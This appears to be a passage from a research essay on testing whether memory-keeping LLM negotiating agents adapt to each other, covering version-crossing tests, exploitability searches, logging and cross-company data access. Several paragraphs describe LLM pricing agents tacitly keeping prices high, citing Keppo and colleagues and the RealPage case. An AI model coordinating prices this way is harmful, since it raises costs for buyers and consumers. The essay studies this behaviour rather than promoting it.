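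Versions of a buyer can't bargain with each other, because they all want to buy. A researcher would instead pair many buyer versions with many seller versions and look for old tactics that become useful again. If the January buyer does better against the December seller than the June and September buyers do, the seller has probably stopped defending against the January buyer's tactics.

### Testing for exploitability

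Crossing versions compares only the policies the agents have used. An exploitability test estimates how badly a policy could do against an opponent that nobody has built yet. The tester freezes the agent and searches for the opponent that does best against it, as in the attacks on KataGo. That opponent's gain over equilibrium play is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

The weekly negotiation has no single equilibrium price, so a tester can use the current buyer as the baseline instead. Suppose this buyer pays 55 on average in January, and a search finds another buyer that pays only 48. In December, the current buyer pays 54, and a search of the same length finds nothing better than 53. The average price has barely moved, but the gap between the current buyer and the best one found has fallen from 7 to 1, mostly because the seller has become much harder to exploit.

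The two searches need the same budget and the same starting points. Otherwise a seller could seem to have become weaker only because one search ran longer. A failed search doesn't prove that a policy is safe, as the second attack on KataGo showed.

### What to save, and who has it

All these tests require snapshots that can be rerun later. For an LLM agent, a snapshot includes the exact model, any adapter, the instructions, the complete memory store and the rules for searching it, the tools and the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues save each agent's skills but give archived opponents the same neutral memory, so that differences in what they remember don't affect the comparison. This makes sense for judging a revised skill, but if a seller's learning consists of its notes on one buyer, replacing those notes would erase what the researcher wants to measure.

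Working out the order of events requires logs that record each side's messages, the result, a stable label for the counterpart, the time of every update, and which notes the software retrieved before each decision. If the seller stopped yielding in week 14, the log should show whether it had just read a new note, received a new model or met a buyer that bargained differently.

When the agents have different owners, no single party holds all of this. The seller's company has the seller's notes and its own copy of the conversation, and the buyer's company has the same for the buyer. A marketplace may have the prices and messages of thousands of pairs, but not the agents' notes. The model's developer has the weights, but may withdraw an old version before anyone wants to test it again. In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic supplied the models, wrote the instructions and ran the market.

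Researchers can create similar conditions in a simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers an open-source environment for studying markets of agents. Microsoft Research's presentation describes it as two-sided, with agents that represent people, hold different information and have competing incentives. A team that added persistent notes and saved every version could use it to run all the tests above, though the results would still come from a simulation.

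One owner acting alone can get further than it might seem. Suppose the seller's company uses its January snapshot in a random tenth of December's negotiations. Together with its old records, this fills three of the four cells in the first table:

- old seller, old buyer: 50
- old seller, new buyer: 40
- new seller, new buyer: 50

The old seller hasn't changed, so its fall from 50 to 40 must come from a change in the buyer or in outside conditions. Comparing this buyer with others can help separate the two. This works best for agents that deal with each other often, though the buyer may learn from meeting both versions of the seller.

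But the method fails in the more suggestive case, where the buyer has learned to counter only the seller's new tactic. In that case, the seller's company would see 50 in all three cells and might conclude that nothing had changed. The fourth figure, 60, appears only when the new seller is paired with the old buyer, and only the buyer's company can run that pairing. Both companies therefore have to cooperate to rule out the closest form of co-adaptation.

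They have good reasons not to. The buyer's notes may reveal the most it is willing to pay. For rival sellers, exchanging notes on pricing could itself make it easier to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues point out that the US Department of Justice targeted this kind of information-sharing in its case against RealPage, which concerned pricing software. An independent auditor could take snapshots from both sides, run the combinations in private and report only the scores.

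### Why little co-adaptation may be happening

Project Deal illustrates the simplest reason to expect little co-adaptation, which is that agents in a large market may rarely meet the same partner twice. Pseudonyms that change between meetings would make learning about a particular partner even harder. An agent could still learn what to expect from a typical partner, but no single partner would have much effect on what it learned.

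Many agents also run on the same few models, so a new model release can change a buyer and a seller at once, for reasons unrelated to either. Developers usually test releases before deploying them. If behaviour depends mostly on the underlying model, as the Moltbook study suggests, the notes agents keep about their partners may have only a small effect. In the earlier e-commerce experiment, most models failed to push prices down even against suppliers that never changed their rules.

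Agents may also adapt to each other for a short time and then stop. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* studies sellers whose pricing programs learn during use. It proves that an important class of these programs converges to the competitive equilibrium, and in its simulations, most other common types did too. Prices stayed high only when every seller used the same version of certain algorithms, and this effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

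That exception is less reassuring for LLM agents, since rival firms may well use the same model. The programs in the study also start without the knowledge of price wars that an LLM has from training. Differences between agents don't always prevent coordination. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed high because the larger one tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed.

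The strongest reason to expect more co-adaptation is that many businesses already interact repeatedly with the same firms. A shop buys from the same suppliers every week, and an airline watches the same competitors on the same routes. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. If a competitor did the same and both systems kept what they learned, each system could recognise the other by its fares, and each airline's revenue would depend on what the other charged. Outsiders would see only the fares, so they couldn't tell whether either system was learning.

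Incentives may also become stronger. Anthropic says it didn't make its market especially competitive, and that companies' agents might face very different incentives from those of volunteers with $100 to spend. A company that loses money on every weekly deal has a reason to improve its agent's notes, and its supplier then has a reason to respond.

Co-adaptation is probably rare among the agents in use today. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes mostly from systems that lack one of the conditions for co-adaptation. Co-adaptation is more likely between a few firms that interact constantly, especially regular suppliers and close competitors, than in open marketplaces or social networks. But the notes kept by those firms' agents are the least likely to become public.
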